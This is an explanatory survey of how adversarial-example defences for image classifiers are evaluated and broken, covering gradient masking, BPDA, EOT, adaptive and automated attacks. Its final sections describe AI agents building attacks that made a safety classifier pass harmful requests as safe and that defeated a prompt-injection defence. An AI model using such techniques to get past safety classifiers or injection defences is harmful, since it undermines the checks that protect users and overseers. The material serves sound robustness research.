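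A later defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combined randomness with another source of masking. It makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, gets predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them by taking the third-highest adjusted score for each label. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Plain projected gradient descent with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. The team then computed the attack on a copy of the model that simply averaged the scores, and the resulting pictures reduced the real defence's accuracy to 32.6%. Adding EOT lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, more draws and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 labels, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%.

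The defence had looked promising partly because its gradients made sense to people. For example, an unlimited attack that started from a blank image and targeted the label "cat" produced an image with the features of a cat. Many robust models have this property, but these results show that a model can have it without being robust.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long computation before classifying, such as a hundred rounds of cleaning up the picture. The gradient through such a chain is a product with one factor for each round, and it can become too small or too large to give an attack a usable direction. If each round multiplies it by 0.3, the result after 100 rounds is about $5\times10^{-53}$, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic. If each round multiplies it by 3, the result is about $5\times10^{47}$, which is too large for a 32-bit number to hold.

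Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variable. The attacker writes the picture as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function chosen so that the cleaning step $g$ leaves every such picture unchanged ($g(h(z))=h(z)$). The attacker can then search over $z$ and ignore $g$.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes an attack on Defense-GAN, which replaces each picture with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attack found pictures that the generator could produce and that still fooled the classifier, so a perfect version of the defence would have failed completely. The real version found the closest picture only approximately, and its errors disrupted the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The paper also used BPDA against PixelDefend, whose designers had ruled out an attack on the whole system because of vanishing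 gradients and the amount of computation required.

### The 2018 study of nine defences

These experiments were part of a test of nine defences from the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Athalye and colleagues kept to the threat model in each paper. For five of the defences, accuracy under attack changed as follows:

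| Defence | Claimed | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend with an ordinary classifier | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

The defences used different image sets and different budgets, so the rows are not comparable. Accuracy also fell to 0% for a defence that switches off random neurons, which its designers had tested with only one gradient step, and to 5% for a method of detecting adversarial examples. Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and the team circumvented six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

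The two exceptions were both forms of adversarial training. The model of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the team could not weaken the claims made for it. The figure published for cascade adversarial training was one of the lowest at the conference, largely because its designers had run a strong attack themselves, and ranking the nine papers by their published figures would have penalised them for doing so.

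### Sabre

BPDA can also make an attack weaker. Sabre, a defence that the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted in 2024, filters noise out of an input before classifying it. According to its designers, it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that the designers' test applied BPDA to the filter even though the filter was already differentiable, so the attack used a crude estimate of the gradient when it could have used the exact one.

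Carlini removed BPDA by changing one line of the evaluation code. Robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell below 5%, and then to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of 7. Robust accuracy was also 0% on CIFAR-10.

The designers responded by adding a step that rounds the pixels. They said it had always been part of the defence and the paper had left it out as an unimportant detail. To keep the defence differentiable, they wrote their own rounding function, but its gradient had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so it steered the attack away from the harmful pictures. Carlini applied BPDA to the rounding, again by changing one line. On CIFAR-10 the attack then succeeded every time, though against a model that Carlini had trained with the designers' code. On MNIST, where the new step turned every pixel fully black or fully white, the attack succeeded only 21% of the time.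 That protection came from the rounding, which on its own had held attacks to a 13% success rate in earlier work.

In late May 2024 the designers released another version, with about 300 lines of changes and their own CIFAR-10 model. This version rounded pixels to one of eight levels with no smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero, as in the cat example, and the model appeared to have 90% robust accuracy. When Carlini switched off the rounding to compute the attack and switched it back on to score the results, robust accuracy was 0%.

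A careful reader could have suspected that the test was flawed without running any code. As Carlini explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), the defence's paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so the attacker could turn every image into the same grey square. With ten digits to choose from, no classifier could then be right more than about 10% of the time. The designers answered that the argument is correct in theory but does not guarantee that a given attack will find the grey square. That is true, but an attack that can't find it is too weak to measure robustness.

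On a set of spoken commands, Sabre's reported accuracy was 83.57% without an attack and as high as 95.68% under attack. The designers attributed this to the filter, which also removes noise from ordinary inputs. Carlini replied that, in that case, leaving the input unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. The designers also said they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several attacks for each input, and had left attacks built for Sabre to future work.

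### Defences that adapt at test time

Sabre's filter is fixed, but some other defences run an optimisation for each input as it arrives, either to clean up the picture or to adjust the network. Their designers call them adaptive, a word that here describes the defence rather than the attack.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested nine of them on CIFAR-10. They also tested the same classifier without the added optimisation, which shows how much the defence contributes. The table gives robust accuracies for five of the nine:

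| Defence | Slowdown | Reported | Re-tested | Without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| AID-Purifier | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Anti-adversaries | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Self-supervised purification | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive denoising | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defences, including SODEF and AID-Purifier, left the classifier less robust than before. Adaptive denoising added some robustness, but less than adversarial training provides, and it made classification 176 times slower.

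The anti-adversary defence changes each picture to make the classifier more confident in the answer it was already going to give. This can't correct a wrong answer, but it flattens the loss, so attacks that rely on gradients or scores stall. An attack that used only the final label was just as successful with the defence as without it.

BPDA is harder to apply to these defences because treating a long optimisation as if it left the picture unchanged can be too crude. Against self-supervised purification, the team therefore averaged the gradients at the intermediate pictures to push all of them towards a wrong answer.

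Some of the original tests had a simpler fault. Their designers ran AutoAttack on the unprotected classifier and then tested the defence on the resulting pictures. When AutoAttack fails, it returns the original picture by default. The classifier under SODEF was already fairly robust, so most of the pictures were unaltered. SODEF scored 60.9% on this set, but 52.2% when the team used an attack that always returned an altered picture.

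### Misleading a black-box attacker

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's gradients, but a defence can still alter the scores to hide which changes to the input bring the attack closer to success. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes and keeps those that reduce the margin, which is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label. When the margin drops below zero, the label has changed.

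*Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, or AAA, is a defence that misreports the margin without ever changing the label. In its linear version, a true margin $m$ appears to the attacker as

$$D(m)=2\left\lfloor\frac{m}{\tau}\right\rfloor\tau+\tau-m$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down and $\tau$ sets how far the scores can shift. With $\tau=6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 1 appears as 5. An attacker who has brought the margin down from 5 to 1 sees it go up, and throws the progress away.

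An attacker who knows the trick can look for higher margins instead. The designers had responded to this objection with a second version, which uses a sine curve to mix rising and falling stretches. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, modified Square Attack to switch direction whenever it stopped making progress, and tested it on 1,000 pictures with 2,500 queries each. On one network, RegNet-Y, accuracy under the linear version was 79.9% against the ordinary attack and 17.5% against the modified one. Under the sine version, it fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

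Fu and colleagues then proposed their own defence, which breaks the reported margin into many short pieces so that neither direction is reliable. They tried four tactics against it. The most damaging, which sometimes accepts a worse picture to escape a dead end, left RegNet-Y with 66.3% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the same tactic barely breaks even the undefended network, leaving it with 61.5% accuracy where the ordinary Square Attack left 3.1%.

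The new defence also does not change the labels the network assigns, so every picture that fools the undefended network still fools the defended one. Fu and colleagues do not claim to stop attackers who look only at labels, and they state that the defence makes no difference against them.

### Basic checks on an attack

When an attack fails, the tester can look for signs that the attack is at fault, for example by checking how its success varies with the budget. A larger budget should never make the attacker less successful, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, applied this check with a budget of 255 brightness levels out of 255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. One attack still left a network with 16% accuracy. The study took this as a sign of gradient masking and concentrated on refining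 another attack, the self-adjusting version of projected gradient descent from AutoAttack.

Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of steps in an attack and checking that its success rate stays the same. If the rate rises, the original search stopped too early. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, but in Sabre's published results accuracy was higher after 100 steps than after one, which means the longer attack did worse.

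Random noise should do worse than an attack that follows the gradient. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random tries for each picture. In the cat example, each try has a 45% chance of landing below 0.55, so ten tries have a 99.7% chance of at least one success. Since the gradient attack never succeeds, something must be wrong with the gradient.

Black-box attacks should not be more successful than white-box ones. The results in the thermometer encoding paper were a warning sign, because images computed on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Testers should compare the attacks image by image, because an average can hide cases where only the black-box attack works. They should also include an attack that uses only the predicted labels, since defences such as AAA can mislead attacks that use scores. Randomised defences also complicate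 the comparison, because most gradient-free attacks work poorly against them.

These checks can expose some bad tests, but not all of them. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would satisfy their whole checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, such as the model of Mądry and colleagues, do not satisfy it. Inspecting a defence's design for rounding and similar operations can also miss gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in models that are differentiable throughout.

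### Indicators of attack failure

Checks like these show that something is wrong, but they don't always show what to fix. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, link six kinds of failure to signs that a program can detect while the attack runs:

| Failure | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
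| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 points very close to the input | EOT |
| Discarded success | The search found a picture that fools the model but returned a different one | Return the best picture found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | More steps or larger ones |
| Poor substitute | The picture fools the substitute model but not the defence | Include the whole defence in the attack |
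| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the budget | A different loss |

Attack code often discarded successful results. The versions of projected gradient descent in the four most widely used attack libraries, including CleverHans and Foolbox, returned the last image from the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one did not.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to defences whose original tests were already known to be faulty. One of these, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the loss extremely jagged, and its original test triggered four of the six indicators. After the team averaged over 2,000 nearby points, kept the best picture and added steps, accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still fired for some pictures, so a better attack might lower it further. For a defence made of several diverse networks, increasing the number of steps from 10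 to 100 alone lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. No indicator fired for an adversarially trained model whose accuracy under attack was 48%.

The team also examined six models with good published results, and the unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten pictures they checked for each. They concluded that the published figures were unreliable but reported no stronger attack, so the models' true robustness remained unknown. A test may still be flawed when no indicator is triggered. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

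### Planted weaknesses

Another way to test an attack is to run it on a model with a known weakness. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter a defended classifier so that an adversarial image is certain to exist within the budget, then run the original attack on it.

Testers start from one clean picture and keep the whole network except its last layer. They generate random variations of the picture, some well inside the budget and others at its edge. They then train a new last layer to give one answer for the clean picture and the inner variations, and another for those at the edge. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each picture at the edge is an adversarial example by construction. They repeat this for many pictures, and the attack passes if it finds an adversarial example at least 95% of the time.

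The test also needs the right level of difficulty. The team runs a random search with about as many tries as the attack gets. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the planted weaknesses are too easy to find, and passing the test is only weak evidence that the attack is good. If the test is too hard, even a good attack may fail it.

For one defence that nobody had yet broken, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The team found in the code that part of the network kept changing during the attack. They fixed this and increased the attack's steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found the planted weakness every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

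A defence with a detector needs two tests. In one, the planted pictures evade the detector, and in the other they trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack on one such defence scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack built to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 99%, and it reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

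The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 of 13 defences. It would also have flagged the original evaluation of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, since Zhang and colleagues found that the attack used there passed the test only 60% of the time.

Two faulty evaluations passed the test, which shows its limits. In one, the attack pushed each picture away from the label the model had predicted rather than away from the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test missed this error because the altered classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, random search found more than 75% of the planted weaknesses, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. Even when an evaluation passes for the right reasons, the result shows only that the attack can find the weaknesses the tester planted, and the defence's real ones may be harder to find.

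An attack can fail the test and still break a defence, as four of the improved attacks in the study did. Their successes still count, but a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

Evaluators also need to check that successful attacks stayed within the threat model. In the first version of their study, Zhang and colleagues ran their attack in several stages and measured each change from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. The total change could be ten times the permitted budget, so some of the apparent successes were outside the threat model. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. For the corrected version, Zhang's team saved the final pictures to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and the original pictures.

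## Building an attack for one particular defence

When a check shows that an attack is too weak, the tester has to build a stronger one. Tramèr and colleagues recorded how they did this for each of the thirteen defences they studied, including the attempts that failed, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the final attack. Hardly any designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The team wanted to know whether those tests were good enough.

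They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. This was not a random sample, but they reported every defence they had initially selected, not just the ones that failed. The designers had claimed white-box robustness for all thirteen, and the team attacked each one under the threat model in its own paper. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed that the results were accurate.

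### From the paper to a working attack

The team first read each paper for reasons the defence might still be vulnerable, then read the code. The code can differ from the paper, as it did for Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each incoming picture with several others and averages the resulting scores. The paper described the adaptive attack differently in the main text and the appendix. The code showed that the designers had used the weaker version, which ran several separate attacks and averaged the finished pictures. This was weak because averaging the pictures from several failed attacks is unlikely to produce one that succeeds.

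Next, the team looked for signs that the original test had fallen short. For Mixup Inference, the adaptive attack did hardly any better than an attack that ignored the defence, which suggested that it wasn't making use of how the defence worked. The team included the blending in the attack and averaged the gradient over the blends at every step. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%. The same model without the defence had 42.5%, so the defence added almost no protection.

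The third step was to choose a loss, which the team considered the most important part of an adaptive attack. One of the thirteen defences assigns each label a fixed point in space and picks the label whose point is nearest to the network's output. Attacks with the standard cross-entropy loss worked poorly because the scores were extreme, with the top one near 0 and the rest near −200. The team replaced that loss with the distance to a wrong label's point, since distance determines which label the defence picks. Accuracy fell from 24% to below 0.5%.

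They then chose an optimiser, the procedure that searches for a high loss, and revised the attack after each disappointing result. Their attack on a defence based on error-correcting codes went through several revisions. The defence trains many networks to answer different yes-or-no questions about a picture, then picks the label whose expected answers best match theirs. Its code applied two operations that cancel out mathematically but make the gradient numerically unstable. Removing them and switching to a different loss reduced accuracy under attack from the reported 57% to below 20%. The team then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, ran every attack from five random starting points, and kept any success found during the search, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

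### Recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues repeatedly found the same few ideas useful, the main one being to keep the attack simple. Every attack they built was simpler than the one in the defence's own paper, and they departed from plain gradient descent only when it failed. A tester can usually find out why a simple attack failed, but this is harder with an attack that has five interacting parts, because any of them could be responsible.

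An attack should cover every part of the defence that affects the answer. One defence cleaned up pictures before classifying them. Its designers computed adversarial examples for the classifier alone and showed that the cleaning made them harmless. An attack that included the cleaning step needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the defended model, about the same as the 15 needed for an undefended one.

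Complicated defences often have parts that an attacker can ignore. One classifier, built on a model of how pictures are generated, used three networks and scored each label by adding up four terms. Measurements showed that only one of the terms differed much between labels, and an attack on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5%.

It can also help to aim for one particular wrong label rather than any wrong label, because the loss is often easier to write down and optimise. The attacker can try every wrong label in turn and keep whichever attempt works. If gradients don't help, a black-box attack may do better.

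The last theme is defences that include adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding, several were less robust than adversarial training alone, probably because the attack used in training was too weak.

### Consistent losses

A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a more successful attack. An optimiser that finds the highest loss within the budget will then find a successful attack whenever there is one. An inconsistent loss can be highest for a picture that the model still classifies correctly, so even a perfect optimiser can miss a successful attack. Gradient masking is a different fault, in which the loss is highest for a successful attack but the optimiser can't find it.

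One example comes from a defence called Asymmetrical Adversarial Training. It has a separate detector for each label, answers with the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the picture if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximised the highest score among the wrong labels:

$$L(x')=\max_{i\ne y}h_i(x')$$

where $h_i$ is the score for label $i$ and $y$ is the correct label. Suppose there are only two labels, the correct one is "cat", and the defence rejects any picture whose top score is below 2. In this invented case, the budget allows two altered pictures:

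| Altered picture | Cat score | Dog score | Designers' loss (dog score) | Dog score minus cat score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 6 | −3 | cat |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | dog |

A perfect optimiser with the designers' loss picks A, because A's 6 is more than B's 3. But A also raises the cat score, so the answer is still "cat" and the attack fails. Picture B would have succeeded, and the optimiser would pick it if the loss were the difference between the scores.

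For every wrong label, Tramèr and colleagues raised the difference until that label won, then raised its score so that the defence would not reject the picture. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary pictures, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, less than adversarial training alone achieves. In a second version of the defence, where an ordinary classifier picks the label and the detectors only check it, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. The team had expected the defence to withstand attack because it was simple and its designers seemed to have done everything right. Doubling the steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so they thought their figures were close to the true ones.

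An attack with an inconsistent loss can still succeed. EMPIR, another of the thirteen, takes a majority vote among three networks. The team attacked the average of the networks' probabilities, knowing that it can disagree with the vote. For instance, if the three networks give "dog" probabilities of 0.98, 0.45 and 0.45 and "cat" the rest, the average favours "dog" but two of the three vote for "cat". The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5%, with a smaller budget than the designers had used when they reported 13.5%.

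### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All, the defence with the jagged loss that Pintor and colleagues later examined, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next. The defence keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero. If $k$ is 2 and a layer produces 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, it passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. If a faint change to the picture raises the third number to 3.1, the layer passes on 5, 0, 3.1 and 0. Small changes can therefore cause abrupt jumps in the network's output, and the gradient gives no warning of them.

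The designers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues saw several gaps in the test. The gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. For their black-box attack, the designers used pictures computed on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest option. But two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random values, so pictures that fool one often fail on the other. The designers also tried no attack that queried the defended model for its scores or labels.

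The team first ran projected gradient descent for 400 steps. The loss went up and down erratically, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss for changes to a clean image of up to 0.1% of the input. It stayed nearly flat, jumped to a new level, and stayed flat again. The gradient gave the slope of one small plateau, which was a poor guide to the direction of adversarial examples.

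They needed the general slope over a wider area. The final attack therefore followed the average gradient around the picture,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is random noise about as large as the perturbation budget. The calculation resembles EOT, but this defence makes no random choices. The attacker adds the randomness to smooth out the jumps. The team estimated the average from 20,000 noisy copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, or two million copies per picture.

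Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network keeps more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding the defence removed nearly all the robustness from the training.

### The Odds are Odd

Many defences try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them. *The Odds are Odd*, one of the thirteen, relies on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. It takes the lead of the predicted label over some other label, measured in logits, and checks how far the lead drops when it adds noise to the picture:

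$$\text{drop}_i(x)=G_i(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[G_i(x+\delta)\big],\qquad G_i(x)=z_y(x)-z_i(x)$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the predicted label and $z_i$ the logit of another label $i$. The defence rejects the picture if the drop is above a threshold for any $i$. The following invented figures, with a threshold of 2, show why standard attacks get caught and what a better one has to do:

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
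|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 6 | 5 | 1 | accepted |
| Attack that makes the model as confident as possible | 28 | 7 | 21 | rejected |
| Attack that makes the smallest change that works | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | rejected |
| Attack that imitates an ordinary picture | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | accepted |

Projected gradient descent tends to produce pictures like the second one, with an abnormally large lead. An attack that looks for the smallest change produces pictures like the third, which are so close to the boundary between two labels that noise pushes them back across it. The designers had also combined projected gradient descent with EOT to make the pictures withstand noise. This helped with the second column of numbers, but the loss still made the numbers in the first column far too high.

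The team instead gave the attack an ordinary picture of another label to imitate. If the original is a cat, the attacker takes a normal photograph of a dog, $x_t$, and changes the cat within the budget to make its logits match the dog's:

$$\min_{x'\in B}\;\big\lVert z(x')-z(x_t)\big\rVert_2^2$$

This technique is called feature matching, and it can also use numbers from layers deeper inside the network. It works against many detectors because they base their decisions on the network's internal numbers. If those numbers are close to the ones an ordinary photo of a dog produces, any test calculated from them should accept the attacker's picture.

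The designers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks on small colour pictures. Feature matching always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the altered pictures. A version of the defence that needed more computation and used ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because it needed looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many ordinary pictures. The team then applied EOT to the matching loss so that the logits would also match under noise. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the defence rejects ordinary pictures.

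Feature matching would probably work less well if the underlying classifier were adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard to make such a classifier's logits for one picture match those for a picture with another label, and they leave open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

### Reusing an attack from an older defence

The averaging attack was adaptive against k-Winners-Take-All, but a tester who runs it unchanged on a new defence is using a ready-made attack.

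ME-Net shows how reusing an existing attack can mislead careful designers. The defence deletes random pixels from a picture and fills them in again before classifying it. Its designers tested it with BPDA, which had already broken similar defences. BPDA skips a troublesome step when computing the gradient, so it dealt with the reconstruction but not with the random deletions. The designers also restarted the attack several times, but this doesn't help much if every step follows the gradient for a single random draw. Averaging the gradient over 40 draws at each step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for a version with adversarial training.

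The designers had also invented two adaptive attacks, but both did worse than the borrowed one. Neither addressed the randomness, so the test was weak even though the designers could reasonably call all three attacks adaptive.

Tramèr and colleagues state an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that for any given attack, somebody can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Another of the thirteen, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, nearly demonstrates this. An earlier detector had rejected pictures whose predicted label changed under noise, and attackers had beaten it by making the model very confident in the wrong answer. The new defence added a second check that would have stopped this attack, rejecting a picture if changing its label takes too many attack steps.

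The designers tested the defence with a loss made of four terms, which is difficult to optimise because progress on one term can undo progress on another. The team's much simpler attack made a picture that the model confidently misclassified, then used binary search to move it back towards the original until it passed both checks. On small colour pictures, accuracy fell to 0% and the detector caught none of the attacks.

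The team therefore recommended using old attacks, including old adaptive ones, only as a preliminary check. They also concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that no tool, however sophisticated, could test every defence thoroughly. As evidence, they cited AutoAttack's results on four of the same defences. It only partly broke two that the team had broken completely, and it could not be applied directly to defences that detect and reject inputs. This is good evidence against relying on a fixed set of attacks, but it doesn't rule out a program that designs a new attack for each defence.

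### Automated search over attack components

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built such a program in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They noticed that people who design adaptive attacks tend to reuse the same components, and divided these into three groups. The first contains search methods and their settings, such as the number of steps and whether to use EOT. The second contains ways to make a model easier to attack, by removing a layer or applying BPDA to it. The third contains loss functions. An attack combines choices from the three groups, and the program looks for the combination that fools the defended model most often.

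The program first tries removing or replacing layers, one at a time, and keeps the version of the model that is easiest to attack. It uses this version only to compute altered pictures, and always scores them on the real defence. It then tries 64 combinations of search method, settings and loss on 100 pictures, using the results so far to decide what to try next. It tests the best quarter on a larger set of pictures, and repeats this step until one attack remains. The program then runs the whole search again on the pictures that attack failed on, and stops when it has a sequence of three attacks.

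Yao and colleagues compared the program with AutoAttack on 24 defended models. On 10 of them, the program lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On the other 14, the two were about equally strong, though the program's attacks, once found, typically ran twice as fast. On five leading models from RobustBench, all based on adversarial training, the two attacks' results differed by less than 0.1 points. Those models are ordinary classifiers with better training, so they have no unusual mechanism for an attack to adapt to.

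For three defences, the researchers could also compare the program with attacks designed by people. The table gives the robust accuracy that each left:

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |

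The program beat the human attack on the first defence only when it could combine eight attacks. With three, it had left 39.54%. For k-Winners-Take-All, the researchers removed the method behind the successful human attack from the program's components to see whether it could find another way, and the program nearly broke the defence completely. People did better on the defences in the other two rows, though the program's attacks would have been enough to show that those defences didn't work.

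A tester who gives an attack too little computing time can greatly overestimate a defence. The program was run on another adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model, with half the usual perturbation budget. Under its normal time limit, it left 63.56% accuracy, little better than AutoAttack. When the researchers let each attack take up to 30 seconds per picture, accuracy fell to 17.70%.

Yao and colleagues claimed to have automated only part of the work. Their program can combine components that people have supplied, but if a defence requires a new kind of component, somebody has to invent and add it. The program also doesn't read the paper describing the defence or work out what the defence's designers overlooked.

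### AutoAdvExBench

AI agents can read papers and write new code, so they could in principle carry out the whole process of building an attack. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* on 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 24 came from a course in which students practise breaking defences, and had code written to be easy to follow. The other 51 were implementations that researchers had published with their papers or that others had written from those papers.

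To get the 51 in the first version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 defences that differed enough from one another and had public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. They reproduced the defences from 46 papers, some of which had more than one implementation.

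An agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered pictures that fool the model. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its level without an attack. This is a lower standard than the near-total breaks in the 2020 study. The researchers caution that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings for them, so an agent's success in the benchmark doesn't show whether the original defence works.

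The agent works through four tasks in order, which shows where it gets stuck. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the real defences in the first version, the agent got this far on the 51 implementations:

| Task | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on a picture in the required format | 31 |
| Get a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Use the gradient for a single-step attack | 13 |
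| Extend this to a successful attack with many steps | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first task, before the agent had attacked anything. Many defences alter pictures with code that the agent could not convert to the required format. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version didn't have. Later failures were more like the ones human attackers have. In one case, a step had no gradient, so the agent invented one that was not zero but didn't point in a useful direction. Giving the agent a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not noticeably improve its success rate.

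In the final version of the study, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences. Combining all the agents raised the figures to 87% and 37%. Success on the exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code. These models are more than a year old, and many of the failures came from ordinary programming problems. Agents have become much better at handling such problems, so current ones would probably do much better.

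### Claudini

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents the narrower task of improving the attack program itself. Like GCG, the attacks search for a string of text that makes a language model produce a desired output. The agent starts with 33 published attacks and their results. It proposes a new attack, writes the code, runs it with a fixed amount of computation, checks the score, and tries again, typically about 100 times. The score is a loss that falls as the desired output becomes more likely.

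The first experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. Claude Opus 4.6 developed its attacks using a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. Its best attack got the model to pass 80% of these as safe, compared with 48% for the best published attack. A second, independent run produced a quite different attack that reached 75%, so the improvement was not limited to one lucky run.

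In the second experiment, the agents worked on three small models and tried to make them produce random sequences of words and word fragments. The researchers then used the resulting programs, without further development, for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. The best programs succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published attack reached 82%, even after a standard tuning program had adjusted its settings over 100 trials. The attack programs still computed a new string for each test case on Meta-SecAlign, but no agent had designed them around that model's defence. The result shows that the agents had found better general-purpose attacks. An agent working directly on Meta-SecAlign might have needed less computation or found other weaknesses.

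The researchers also tested how much the agents relied on earlier human work. Some agents started with all 33 published attacks, and others with only GCG and access to the internet. The table shows the lowest loss they reached on one of the small models:

| Agent | With all 33 attacks | With GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Even in the restricted condition, Opus 4.6 found another published attack online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. The attack library therefore helped the agents a great deal.

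Most of the agents' progress came from combining parts of existing attacks and tuning the result. One of the best programs, for example, merged two versions of an attack from 2024 with a technique from another attack. The few new ideas were mostly ways to help a stalled search, such as changing part of the string at random. *Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have held the agents back by making them run a complete attack to test every idea, whereas a person would try out smaller pieces first.

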